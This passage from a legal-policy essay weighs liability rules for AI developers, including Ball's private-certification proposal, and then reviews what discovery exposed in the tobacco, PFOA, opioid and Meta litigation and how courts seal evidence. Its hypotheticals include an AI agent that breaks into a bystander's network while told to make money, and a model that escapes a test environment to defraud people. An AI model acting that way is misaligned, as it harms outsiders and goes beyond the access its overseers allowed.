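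Polinsky and Shavell also disagree with Goldberg and Zipursky about what product liability law is for. Polinsky and Shavell leave fairness out of their calculation, as economists usually do in this kind of analysis. Goldberg and Zipursky object that this omits the basic principle that someone wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable. They concede that product liability is expensive and that juries sometimes make indefensible decisions, but they would fix these faults one by one.

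Neither side called for immediate abolition. Polinsky and Shavell said that changing the law would require more detailed study. They thought liability was more likely to be worthwhile for products that are not widely sold, because customers and regulators pay less attention to them.

### Why the argument is weaker for strangers

Polinsky and Shavell also accept that their argument is weaker when a company injures people who are not its customers. Their examples are an oil spill that harms fishermen and a chemical factory explosion that injures people living nearby. The fishermen cannot punish the oil company by taking their business elsewhere, and Calder cannot punish the developer that way either.

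Suppose, for example, that a product would injure 100 customers a year if its maker took no care, and that each injury costs $100,000. Market pressure and regulation reduce the number of injuries to 30, and liability reduces it to 28, which prevents another $200,000 of harm. If the 28 remaining victims all sue and are fully compensated, they receive $2.8 million. If legal expenses equal that amount, the system spends 14 times as much on them as it saves by preventing injuries.

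If the victims are strangers instead, there is no market pressure, and regulation alone reduces the injuries only to 80. Liability that reduces them to 28 would then prevent $5.2 million of harm for the same $2.8 million in legal expenses. The calculation leaves out the cost of the precautions and the value of compensation, but it shows why Shavell could doubt product liability and still defend strict liability for dangerous activities.

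Calder is a stranger, so the skeptics' best economic argument does little to defeat her claim. Epstein's objections are also weaker in her case. Goldberg and Zipursky cite him for the libertarian complaint that product liability prevents people from accepting more danger for a lower price, but nobody offered Calder a lower price.

The argument is stronger when people sue over chatbots they chose to use. Chatbots are widely sold, and a developer whose chatbot hurts people may lose customers. But Polinsky and Shavell also relied on regulation to keep such products safe, and Ramakrishnan thinks frontier AI has nothing like the testing and reporting rules that apply in other industries. Users may also find it hard to judge how dangerous a chatbot is, which would weaken the market pressure.

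### Ball's objection to liability for misuse

Ball accepts that developers should be liable for some harm to strangers. If a model escaped from a developer's own test environment and began defrauding people, he thinks the victims could sue, and probably should be able to. But he objects to holding a developer responsible when a customer misuses its model.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks this is sensible because people use such technologies in so many ways that a company liable for all misuse would be paying for harms throughout society. He argues that the problem is worse with AI because tort liability depends on which harms a company could have foreseen, and a developer of human-level intelligence could foresee almost anything that people do with intelligence.

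This is a good argument against making developers pay for every crime that involves AI. It is less persuasive against negligence law, under which a careful developer would not be liable. The comparison with a phone company is also imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor how people use it. Ball lists both kinds of safeguard among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also thinks it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with AI-enabled fraud while developers do nothing to prevent it.

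### Replacing tort claims with contracts

In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that contracts could replace much of tort law. Software companies already use them to disclaim nearly all liability, but he doubts that courts will let AI developers do so forever. He imagines that a business that wants to use an AI agent would have its own AI system negotiate terms with the developer's. The developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of coverage for mistakes, and offer a hospital much less because its work is riskier. In return for taking part, developers would be protected from tort claims.

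This could well be better for the florist than a lawsuit, because the florist would know in advance what the developer would pay. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. For catastrophes, the essay instead suggests collective insurance like the nuclear power industry's.

But Calder has no contract. The Hyperdimensional essay says that contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a reader's comment beneath it points out that what a bystander would accept in a negotiation depends on what she could get in court without a deal. If she has no right to sue, the developer and its customer have little reason to offer her anything, because every dollar they promise to strangers makes their own deal more expensive. Only a legal minimum would protect her, and lawmakers would have to decide how high to set it.

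### Private oversight in exchange for protection

Ball's 2025 paper sets out a more developed plan. Developers could volunteer for supervision by private organizations and receive protection from some tort claims in return. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private organizations to write safety and security standards. These organizations must be technically competent and independent of the industry.
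2. A developer chooses one of them. The organization certifies the developer if it meets the standards, and audits it once a year.
3. While it is certified, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private organization can also withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
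5. The commission periodically checks the private organizations. If one of them has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified loses protection.

Much of the idea comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, who wrote about discovery with Ryan. Ball wants several organizations to compete because he thinks a single government regulator would be slow, underfunded and exposed to lobbying by AI companies and by professions that AI threatens. Competition could also encourage the organizations to find better ways of testing models.

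Developers might all choose the most lenient organization. The last step is meant to prevent this, since a careful developer would not want to risk losing its own protection by sharing an organization with a careless one. But the commission may hesitate to impose this penalty because it would expose careful developers to lawsuits along with careless ones. Ball calls it a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

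The plan has one large advantage over lawsuits. An auditor can examine a developer every year, before anyone gets hurt, and can insist on tests the developer would rather not run, while Calder's lawyer can investigate only after an accident.

### What an injured outsider would lose

It is unclear whether the protection would cover Calder's case. The user told the agent to make money, not to break into her network, so she could argue that the agent malfunctioned and nobody misused it. The developer would reply that giving an agent such a loose instruction was itself misuse. Courts or the legislature would have to decide what counts as misuse.

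If the user had told the agent to steal her bank details, the protection would clearly apply. She could still sue the user, who might have no money or be impossible to find. Ordinary carelessness would no longer be enough to sue the developer. She would have to show at least gross negligence, and make that accusation plausible before discovery. If she failed, she would lose her best chance of discovery as well as her compensation. She might get some of the developer's records by subpoena in a suit against the user, but probably not records of its internal debates about whether the agent was safe to release.

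Ball suggests some softer versions. One would limit full protection to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million in property damage. Above that level, courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. This would help the victims of a very large attack but not Calder, who lost $1.8 million. Another version would replace full protection with this presumption in every case. Calder could then sue for ordinary carelessness, but she would have to overcome the presumption. Ball expects that some developers would not join on those terms.

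He describes the plan as a market test, because developers could choose between private oversight and the existing tort system. But victims would have no such choice, and the system developers prefer may be worse for them. Suppose misuse of a developer's models causes $30 million of harm a year. Under the tort system, the developer compensates every victim in full, and each side spends $15 million on legal costs. Certification would cost the developer $20 million and reduce the harm to $20 million, but the victims would recover nothing. The last column shows certification with a fund that charges the developer $10 million and pays it all to victims.

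| Who bears the cost | Tort system | Certification | Certification with a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $45m | $20m | $30m |
| Victims | $15m | $20m | $10m |
| Total | $60m | $40m | $40m |

Certification saves society $20 million here, mostly by avoiding legal costs, but leaves victims $5 million worse off. With the fund, both sides do better than under the tort system. The example overstates how much lawsuits compensate victims, because many real victims would never trace the harm to a developer and would recover nothing under either system.

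Ball's outline includes no such fund, although the vaccine program he praises for its efficiency is built around one. Adding one would answer much of the complaint about compensation. But Calder still could not make the developer explain what its agent had done, and the public would learn about the developer's mistakes only if its auditor chose to publish them or was legally required to.

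## What past lawsuits revealed that regulators had missed

Ball's plan would replace some lawsuits with annual audits, so its downside depends partly on how often lawsuits uncover things that auditors and regulators would miss. Wagner thinks that, without lawsuits, people might still be using products now known to be "exceedingly dangerous".

The best-known evidence comes from long legal fights over tobacco, the chemical PFOA, opioids and social media. In each, the companies could conceal both the danger and how much they knew about it. Outsiders often discovered the danger long before they saw the companies' records, so the two discoveries need separate dates.

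### Tobacco

In 1950 medical researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the U.S. Surgeon General accepted the link in 1964, so the danger was known without lawsuits. But regulators had little power over cigarettes. The FDA claimed authority over them in 1996, the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the authority only in 2009. Officials also knew little about what cigarettes contained. From 1986 manufacturers had to send the health secretary a list of ingredients, but according to *Hiding in the Shadows*, the list gave no details of individual brands, and the secretary could not share it with the public or even with other agencies.

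Injured smokers were the first to obtain tobacco companies' internal files. Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, sued three manufacturers in 1983. In *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, Walburn (1999) counts about 1.7 million pages from her case and other injury suits of the 1980s. The documents include a 1972 memo in which an official of the industry's lobby group described a strategy of creating doubt about the health charges without denying them. A jury awarded Cipollone's widower $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award, and the family eventually dropped the case.

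In 1994 somebody anonymously sent Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, 4,000 pages of internal records from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo among them, the company's general counsel called nicotine addictive, 25 years before the Surgeon General did. The source was Merrell Williams, a paralegal whom a law firm had hired to sort the company's records for its defense against smokers' lawsuits. Williams would probably never have seen the papers without those suits, though people often cite the leak as proof that whistleblowers can substitute for lawsuits.

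Minnesota's attorney general and Blue Cross, a health insurer, sued the same year, accusing the industry of fraud and seeking repayment of the cost of treating smokers. Stawicki (1998) reported in *Lung Cancer...more testimony in tobacco trial* that internal memos at the 1998 trial showed British American Tobacco's scientists had visited North American researchers in the 1950s and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. The first witness, Richard Hurt, ran the Mayo Clinic's center for nicotine dependence. He testified that he "had not even dreamed" how much work the companies had done on nicotine, particularly on manipulating it through the chemistry of the cigarette, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Papers Surprised Him, Expert Says*. If a leading specialist did not know this, the companies had probably kept it from almost everyone else.

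Hurt later said the trial had produced more than 33 million pages, about 20 times as many as the earlier suits. The settlement required the companies to set up a public depository for their documents and stop advertising cigarettes on billboards, according to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008). Later that year 46 other states reached a settlement that put documents on the internet and committed the companies to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years. *Open doorway to truth* estimates that the disclosure terms of the two settlements released about 70 million pages.

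Some of this would have come out anyway. In 1994 the FDA's own investigators found that Brown & Williamson had developed a high-nicotine tobacco plant, and Jeffrey Wigand, a former executive there, went public soon afterwards. But neither the investigators nor Wigand could have produced an archive of this size. Japan Tobacco was not part of the 46-state settlement. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* counted only 24 legal cases related to the company by 2008, compared with 3,329 aimed at British American Tobacco, and described Japan Tobacco's activities as lacking any transparency. The comparison is rough, because Japan Tobacco also had its government's support.

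The archive also has gaps. Companies still withhold documents they consider privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* reports that these include drafts of presentations the companies gave to a scientific committee advising the FDA. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* found detailed evidence of Philip Morris's efforts to understand addiction only up to 2006.

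### PFOA in West Virginia

DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that hardly breaks down in nature, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Its researchers found in 1961 that PFOA enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1981, after hearing of birth defects in rats, the company checked seven babies born to its workers and found eye defects in two. In 1984 it found PFOA in the tap water of nearby communities but did not tell the residents.

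The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew very little of this. A 1976 law had let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay in use without new tests, and the agency relied on manufacturers to report signs of serious danger. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of illegally withholding evidence that PFOA passed from mothers to their babies and had contaminated public water. DuPont settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

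The EPA had that evidence because of a lawsuit over dying cattle. In 1998 Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying next to a DuPont landfill, called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. Veterinarians chosen by DuPont and the EPA blamed Tennant's poor care of the herd. Bilott sued in 1999, came across a reference to PFOA and persuaded the judge to make DuPont hand over its files on the chemical, which ran to more than 110,000 pages. In March 2001 he sent the EPA and other agencies a 972-page submission based on what he found. DuPont asked a court to stop him from giving the government such material, but the judge refused.

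The files proved what DuPont knew, but not how PFOA affected people who drank it. Local residents brought a class action, and the 2004 settlement paid for that research. About 69,000 people gave blood samples and medical histories. By 2012, a panel of three epidemiologists accepted by both sides had reported probable links to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. Research of this kind is close to the remedy Lahav later proposed for cases where nobody has done the needed studies. In 2017, DuPont and a company it had spun off paid $671 million to settle about 3,500 injury claims.

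Regulators moved more slowly. In 2002 West Virginia, advised by a team that included DuPont staff, adopted a safety level for PFOA in drinking water of 150 parts per billion, although DuPont's internal limit was one part per billion. The main American manufacturers agreed with the EPA in 2006 to phase PFOA out by 2015, but the agency did not set a national limit for drinking water until 2024, 26 years after Tennant's phone call.

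Scientists would probably have found PFOA eventually without the lawsuit. Researchers had noticed fluorine compounds in donated blood as early as 1968, and in 2000 the manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA and a related chemical. But scientists might well have taken much longer to find PFOA in Parkersburg's water, and blood samples could not have shown that DuPont had known it was there since 1984. Of the four cases, this one supports Wagner's argument best, because the suit revealed a danger that the agency was responsible for regulating but did not understand.

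### Opioids

Regulators had far more information about opioids. Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release painkiller, in 1996. The FDA had approved a label saying that slow absorption was believed to make the drug less prone to abuse, although Purdue had no trials showing this. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) received reports that tracked opioid shipments down to the pharmacy. Newspapers were describing widespread abuse by 2001, and in 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

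Federal prosecutors also had evidence that Purdue knew of significant abuse in the drug's first years. They described the evidence in a confidential 2006 memo, which The New York Times reported on in 2018. Purdue maintained that it had learned of the problem only in 2000.

People who had become addicted to OxyContin sued Purdue in the early 2000s and mostly lost, but states, counties, cities and tribes did much better in the following decade. In 2019 the Massachusetts attorney general made public a complaint that quoted Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue. He had predicted a "blizzard of prescriptions" at the drug's launch, and in 2001 he wanted the company to blame people who abused it. Local governments' suits uncovered a 2009 email in which a sales manager at another manufacturer, Mallinckrodt, compared demand for its pills to demand for Doritos. Court filings in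 2020 showed that the consulting firm McKinsey had suggested in 2017 that Purdue pay distributors a rebate for customers who overdosed.

The public learned a lot from these records about the companies' motives, but much less about the danger. The most widely reported figure from the litigation was the 76 billion pills of two common opioids that companies shipped between 2006 and 2012. It came from a DEA database and became public in 2019 only after newspapers fought for it in court. The agency had known about the shipments all along and had done too little to stop them.

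The companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in total, mostly to governments, and an online archive now holds millions of their records. But American doctors' opioid prescribing had peaked around 2012, and by 2019 illegal fentanyl was causing most opioid deaths. Earlier disclosure might have saved many lives. But journalists, doctors and coroners had already found the epidemic, and for most of its worst years officials' lack of will to act was a bigger obstacle than the lack of company records.

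### Social media and teenagers

No American agency reviews the design of a social media platform before children use it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deception and against companies that collect data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Officials learned about teenagers' mental health largely from outside research and from what companies chose to tell them.

A whistleblower revealed evidence of Instagram's effects on teenagers before lawsuits did. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released thousands of screenshots of internal documents, some of which showed that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. According to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, the documents also covered Project Daisy, which tried to relieve teenagers' stress by making "like" counts less visible.

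The attorneys general of 33 states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in federal court in October 2023. According to an unsealed version of their complaint, Meta received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 between early 2019 and mid-2023. School districts and families were also suing. In a November 2025 filing, the school districts' lawyers described a Meta experiment called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness (Insurance Journal, 2025). Meta ended the research, and according to the filing it later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta's spokesman replied that the method was flawed and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes".

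Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group critical of the industry, summarized the filing in a press release. It wrote that by 2020, Meta's growth team had calculated that the company would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes a 2016 email in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that telling parents about teenagers' live videos would probably "ruin the product from the start". It also reports the plaintiffs' claim that Meta's researchers had found mild problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and severe problems among 3.1%, and that the company published only the smaller figure.

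After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, a post by prominent critics of social media, announces a catalog of 31 internal Meta studies from 2018 to 2024. Some became known through Haugen and others through discovery. The post also argues that the results of Meta's Project Mercury experiment match what academic researchers had found. That makes the experiment better evidence of what Meta knew than of a danger nobody else had noticed. The finding is also limited because participants knew they had quit Facebook, which may have affected how they said they felt.

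Whistleblowers kept coming forward. One of them, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar, told the Senate in 2023 about a large survey of harmful experiences on Instagram. *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears* (Dinzeo, 2026) reported that he repeated his account to a Tennessee jury in July 2026 and said the company had restricted access to the findings. Without the lawsuits, the public would still have known a good deal about Meta's research, but it would probably not have seen Zuckerberg's emails or the growth team's estimates, and Meta would not have had to answer for them under oath.

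The disclosures also seem to have made Meta more careful about what it studied. In written answers to the Senate, the former Meta researcher Sattizahn (2025) said lawyers had forbidden some studies because having the data would be "risky" for the company. He wrote that, with rare exceptions, they had edited the results of every report he published internally after Haugen's leak. According to After Babel, a judge in the District of Columbia found in a separate case in October 2025 that Meta's lawyers had coached researchers to hide or block studies of harm to teenagers. She refused to let the company keep the communications secret as privileged legal advice. This is direct evidence for Ramakrishnan's worry that companies avoid finding out about risks, although here a leak prompted this avoidance as much as a lawsuit did.

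Juries began to decide cases in 2026. The ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that in March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked as a child. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ruled against Meta. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* puts that verdict at $375 million and reports that a judge later added $567 million for measures to protect young users.

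The states' own trial against Meta opened on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later, before Zuckerberg's expected testimony. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use in $18B settlements* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms:

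- users under 18 get two hours a day by default, and only a parent can lift the limit;
- the apps are blocked for them from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees otherwise;
- Meta must stop showing them how many likes a post has;
- an independent auditor checks compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

These terms could change teenagers' lives more than anything Congress had passed. The rule on likes returns to a problem that Project Daisy had tried to address in 2019. The money will hurt Meta less, because it is spread over ten years and comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. California's summary mentions no public document archive like the one the tobacco companies had to create. Still, records from the other cases continued to emerge. In October 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm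 Critic Haidt*, newly unredacted documents showed that Meta had set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, one of the people behind After Babel.

### Private plaintiffs and attorneys general

The table lists one important finding from each set of lawsuits, except tobacco, which has two. The last column shows how much time passed between the company learning of the problem and its records being published. The dates are approximate because companies rarely learn something on a single day.

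| Finding | Company knew | Public learned of the danger | Public saw company records | Years until records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1950s | 1950–1964 | 1998 | About 40 |
| Nicotine is addictive | 1963 | 1988 or earlier | 1994 | 31 |
| PFOA in local tap water | 1984 | 2000–2001 | 2001 | 17 |
| OxyContin abuse | 1996–2000 (disputed) | 2000–2001 | 2018–2019 | About 20 |
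| Quitting Facebook may improve mood | 2019–2020 | About 2020 | 2025 | 5–6 |

PFOA was the only case in which the public learned of the danger and saw the records at about the same time. In the other cases, scientists or journalists had usually found the danger already, and the lawsuits mainly showed that the company had known too.

In the four cases, individual plaintiffs like Calder also deserve less credit than the democratic argument might suggest. Tennant's suit is the only one in which an ordinary person's claim brought the company's files to light and led to almost everything that followed. Smokers forced the release of the first tobacco records, but Minnesota obtained most of the archive and made it public. Governments brought nearly all the successful opioid suits. In the social media litigation, the attorneys general produced the figures on underage users, and the school districts'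 lawyers publicized Project Mercury. The credit is hard to divide further because a single federal judge in California oversaw both sets of claims and the plaintiffs coordinated their discovery.

States can demand documents before suing and can afford a case that lasts four years. They may also care more than a private plaintiff about getting records published. But officials can decline to sue, as most did with tobacco until the 1990s. Private lawyers also did much of the work in the states' cases, so the line between private and public suits is less sharp in practice than in law. Minnesota hired a private firm for a share of the recovery, as did many of the local governments that sued over opioids.

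### Bendectin and breast implants

Lawsuits can also spread false alarms. More than 30 million women took Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, from 1956 onwards. In the late 1970s, parents began suing its manufacturer, Merrell, claiming the drug had caused their children's birth defects. About 2,000 claims followed. Merrell stopped selling the drug in 1983, citing the cost of litigation and insurance, although the FDA had never found it unsafe.

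By the time the Supreme Court heard one of the Bendectin cases, *Daubert* (1993), more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients had failed to show that the drug caused birth defects. Nearly every plaintiff eventually lost, though Merrell, the manufacturer, reportedly spent around $100 million on its defense. After the drug left the market, the rate of birth defects did not fall, but hospital admissions for severe morning sickness rose. American women had no approved drug for the condition until 2013, when the FDA approved a pill with the same two active ingredients.

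Silicone breast implants are a more complicated example. Women had used them since the 1960s without the FDA requiring proof that they were safe. In 1984 a plaintiff's lawyer found internal documents suggesting that Dow Corning, the main manufacturer, had tested its implants poorly and knew that silicone could leak. A court order kept the documents secret. After a verdict in 1991, some of them reached the FDA, which in January 1992 asked doctors to stop using the implants.

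Thousands of women then sued, claiming that silicone had given them lupus and similar immune diseases. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995 and later agreed to a plan worth about $3.2 billion. Large studies, beginning in 1994, found no convincing link between silicone and these diseases. In 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reached the same conclusion. The FDA allowed general sales of silicone implants again in 2006.

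Yet the committee also found that ruptures, hardening and repeat operations were common and serious. The plaintiffs were therefore right that the manufacturers had done too little research and that implants often failed, but they were probably wrong that implants caused the diseases for which most of the money was paid. A jury that is rightly angry about what discovery reveals may overlook weak scientific evidence in the same case.

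### When lawsuits added information

The implant and Bendectin cases suggest that discovery is a good way to learn what a company knew, but not what its product does. DuPont's files were valuable because the company had done its own water testing. When nobody has done the research, as with the long-term effects of implants, a case may reach a jury before scientists have an answer. The PFOA settlement avoided this by paying for independent studies before anyone could collect damages for disease, though sick residents had to wait until 2012 for the results.

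Lawsuits also added the most when an agency had no other way to get the information. The EPA relied on DuPont to report its own findings, whereas the DEA already had records of opioid shipments in a database. When an official has the facts and ignores them, a plaintiff's lawyer can add little except by embarrassing the official.

Luck mattered more than either theory of tort law accounts for. Tennant reached a lawyer who understood chemicals and whose firm let him spend years on a case about a farmer's cattle. If Tennant had called someone else, the matter might have ended with the veterinarians' report.

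All this evidence comes from cases that became famous, often because their documents were shocking. Suppose lawyers bring 1,000 product safety suits, discovery uncovers a hidden danger in 20 of them, and journalists write books about ten of those 20. Someone who read all ten books would think that lawsuits nearly always reveal something, when only 2% of the suits did. The Bendectin litigation is well known partly because it reached the Supreme Court, but nobody compiles an archive or makes a film about an ordinary suit that cost a careful company $500,000 and revealed nothing.

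The sample may also be biased the other way, since some plaintiffs find a real danger and settle without telling anyone. A fairer test would draw closed cases at random and check whether discovery in each had revealed a danger that the responsible agency did not know about. The study of car recalls that Ramakrishnan cites comes closer to this than the famous cases do, but it covers one industry with an unusually active safety regulator. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of products in general.

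## How much of what discovery finds becomes public

In 2010 Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died after her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a Georgia highway. Her parents sued General Motors and found that the car's ignition switch was faulty, that people at GM had long known about it, and that the company had quietly replaced the part in newer Cobalts. The Meltons wanted to warn other drivers, but a protective order forbade them to share what they had learned. Both sides had agreed to the order in 2011, and a state judge had signed it, explaining that "the role of litigation is not to regulate GM". GM began recalling the cars only in 2014. The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million vehicles, and the defect played a part in 124 deaths.

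*Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to introduce a study of how easily courts grant such orders. It cites a former chief counsel of the federal car-safety agency, who said the agency could have acted sooner with the Meltons' evidence. The agency might not have done so, since it had looked at complaints about these cars in 2007 and 2010 and decided against a formal investigation. But it did not know then about the replaced part, which might well have changed its decision.

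### When a court may keep evidence secret

Unless a court forbids it, Calder could give the developer's files to a newspaper on the day she receives them. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a judge issue a protective order forbidding this for "good cause", to protect someone from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense". Many protective orders cover everything a party chooses to mark as confidential. Calder's lawyer must keep the documents the developer marks confidential secret, but she can challenge a marking, and the developer must then justify it.

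Plaintiffs' lawyers often agree to these orders because they want the documents quickly, and a company hands them over more readily if they will stay private. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the parties' agreement is enough to justify an order. Three require the trial judge to check for good cause even when the parties agree. Two require this only if someone later challenges the secrecy. One of those two is the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where several leading AI developers are based. In 1995 the Judicial Conference, which oversees the federal courts' rules, rejected an amendment that would have let the parties' agreement replace good cause.

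The right to free speech does not help Calder much. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a small religious group sued two newspapers for defamation. The newspapers obtained information about the group's donors and members through discovery, and the trial judge barred them from publishing it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that pretrial discovery had not traditionally been open to the public and that the newspapers could still publish the same facts if they learned them some other way.

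The public gains a right to see a document once a party files it to persuade the judge, for example by attaching an internal message to a summary judgment brief. Even if both sides want the document sealed, most federal courts require a compelling interest in secrecy, and the judge must explain, for each document, why the public should not see it and why blacking out a few lines would not be enough. Trade secrets, medical records and national security can justify sealing, but embarrassment cannot. Courts usually seal documents more readily if they were filed only in a dispute over discovery.

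A settlement is a private contract, and in most cases no judge has to approve it. Most settlements never enter a court file, so there is nothing to seal. In *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Grossman (2008) argues that secret settlements are rare, citing a Federal Judicial Center study that found a sealed settlement in only one of every 227 federal civil cases. But he also lists a promise of confidentiality among the four usual parts of a settlement, which suggests that the study missed most of the secrecy.

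| Kind of secrecy | What it hides | Official test |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Documents and testimony exchanged in discovery | Good cause |
| Sealing order | Documents filed with the court | Usually a compelling interest, with specific findings |
| Confidential settlement | The terms, and often what the plaintiff learned | Usually none |

Most of the evidence would stay private even if the court sealed nothing. If Calder received 50,000 pages and attached 300 of them to her summary judgment brief, the public could read 0.6% of what she received. If she settled before filing the brief, the public might not be able to read any of those pages.

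### Evidence that courts sealed

In October 2000 Barb Barber was unloading a Remington Model 700 rifle on a family hunting trip in Montana when it fired and killed her nine-year-old son, Gus. She insisted her finger was not near the trigger. Twelve years earlier and 85 miles away, another Model 700 had gone off in a 13-year-old's hands and wounded his brother in both legs. That family had sued in federal court, and the court had sealed the record under the name "Sealed v. Sealed". Remington maintained for years that the rifle was safe, but according to Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, the sealed papers included evidence that the company had known about the defect for decades.

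Gus's father later got the court to unseal part of the record. He told the researchers that without the secrecy his son might still be alive. Nobody can be sure, because the Barbers might never have heard of the earlier case even if the file had been open. But court records mattered more than usual here because Congress has barred the federal consumer-safety agency from regulating guns, so no official could order a recall.

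Courts also kept evidence about opioids from the public. In West Virginia's first suit against Purdue, filed in 2001, the judge sealed evidence about OxyContin's risks while overdose deaths were rising. A protective order that both sides had requested kept the video of Richard Sackler's 2015 deposition sealed for years. Such orders partly explain the long delay before the public saw Purdue's records.

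Parties sometimes cannot defend the secrecy they asked for. In one case a trial court let them seal 8,000 pages, but when an appeals court asked them to justify this, they tried to protect only one page.

### How often judges refuse

For decades, opponents of reform told Congress that judges examined requests for secrecy carefully, and nobody had good enough data to check. In their 2024 study, Engstrom and colleagues tested this claim on protective orders that both sides had requested. They used the dockets (official logs) of 2.2 million federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2012, with entries through 2014. They labeled 2,250 docket entries by hand, then trained a computer model to find and classify the rest.

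About 45% of all requests for protective orders were joint. Judges granted 95% to 97% of joint requests each year. More than half of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 joint requests had never refused one. Joint requests appeared in only 2.8% of all cases, but many cases end before discovery. They appeared in 8.5% of cases filed in 2012 in which the defendant had answered the complaint.

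Allan Erbsen, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, points out that a high approval rate is troubling only if judges should have refused some of the requests. Lawyers might ask for secrecy only when they have a good reason. To check, the researchers read 300 of the approved orders. Only 32% included any mention of good cause, and 17% included a reason specific to the case. The researchers also read 100 refusals and found that many of the errors that led judges to refuse requests also appeared in the approved orders. This is better evidence of rubber-stamping than the approval rate, because it suggests that whether a flawed request succeeded depended largely on the judge.

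The 2026 study used similar methods to examine sealing in more than 2 million federal cases filed between 2005 and 2011. About 3% of all the cases, and 10% of those that reached summary judgment, contained a sealed document. Judges granted about 90% of sealing requests by the computer model's estimate, and 96% in a sample the researchers read themselves. They think the model overcounted refusals. Among judges with at least ten rulings, between 12% and 15% had never refused a request.

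The sample contained more than 600 orders, and few of them showed the reasoning that the law requires:

- about half cited no legal standard at all;
- those that did cite one most often cited good cause, which is usually the wrong standard for sealing;
- 10% tried to apply the law to the facts of the case, and 3% made a specific finding of fact;
- more than half sealed entire filings, such as a whole summary judgment brief.

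Judges were no stricter where the law demands the most from them. They refused only 1.6% of sealing requests connected with summary judgment.

Engstrom and colleagues blame this partly on district courts' local rules, some of which misstate the law. The rule for federal courts in Chicago, for example, allows sealing for "good cause", although the appeals court above them requires a compelling interest. A more basic problem is that hardly anyone objects to sealing requests. Opponents contested about one in 14, and three-quarters got no response.

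Calder has good reason to stay silent. Opposing a sealing request might take $20,000 of her lawyer's time and add nothing to her compensation. The developer might also pay her an extra $200,000 for a confidential settlement. If publishing the files would have had a 25% chance of preventing another $1.8 million accident, secrecy costs other people an expected $450,000, but they don't know they have anything to object to. A 2025 study by the law professor Elizabeth Rowe found that outsiders stepped in to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3% of the federal cases with a sealing request.

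The newest cases in the two Engstrom studies date from 2012, before most of the litigation over opioids and social media and long before anyone sued over a frontier AI model. Rowe looked at dockets from 2019 to 2023 and found that sealing requests were still common and rarely opposed, so practice has probably not changed much. Neither Engstrom study covers state courts, which hear most tort cases, including the Meltons'.

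The researchers also read docket entries and orders, not the sealed documents, so they cannot say how many of those documents revealed a danger and how many contained only private information such as bank details. A 2019 Reuters investigation came closer to answering this by examining the 115 largest groups of federal product-liability suits. It found that judges had let the parties file evidence relevant to public health or safety under seal in about half of them. Smaller cases may be different.

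### The case for confidentiality

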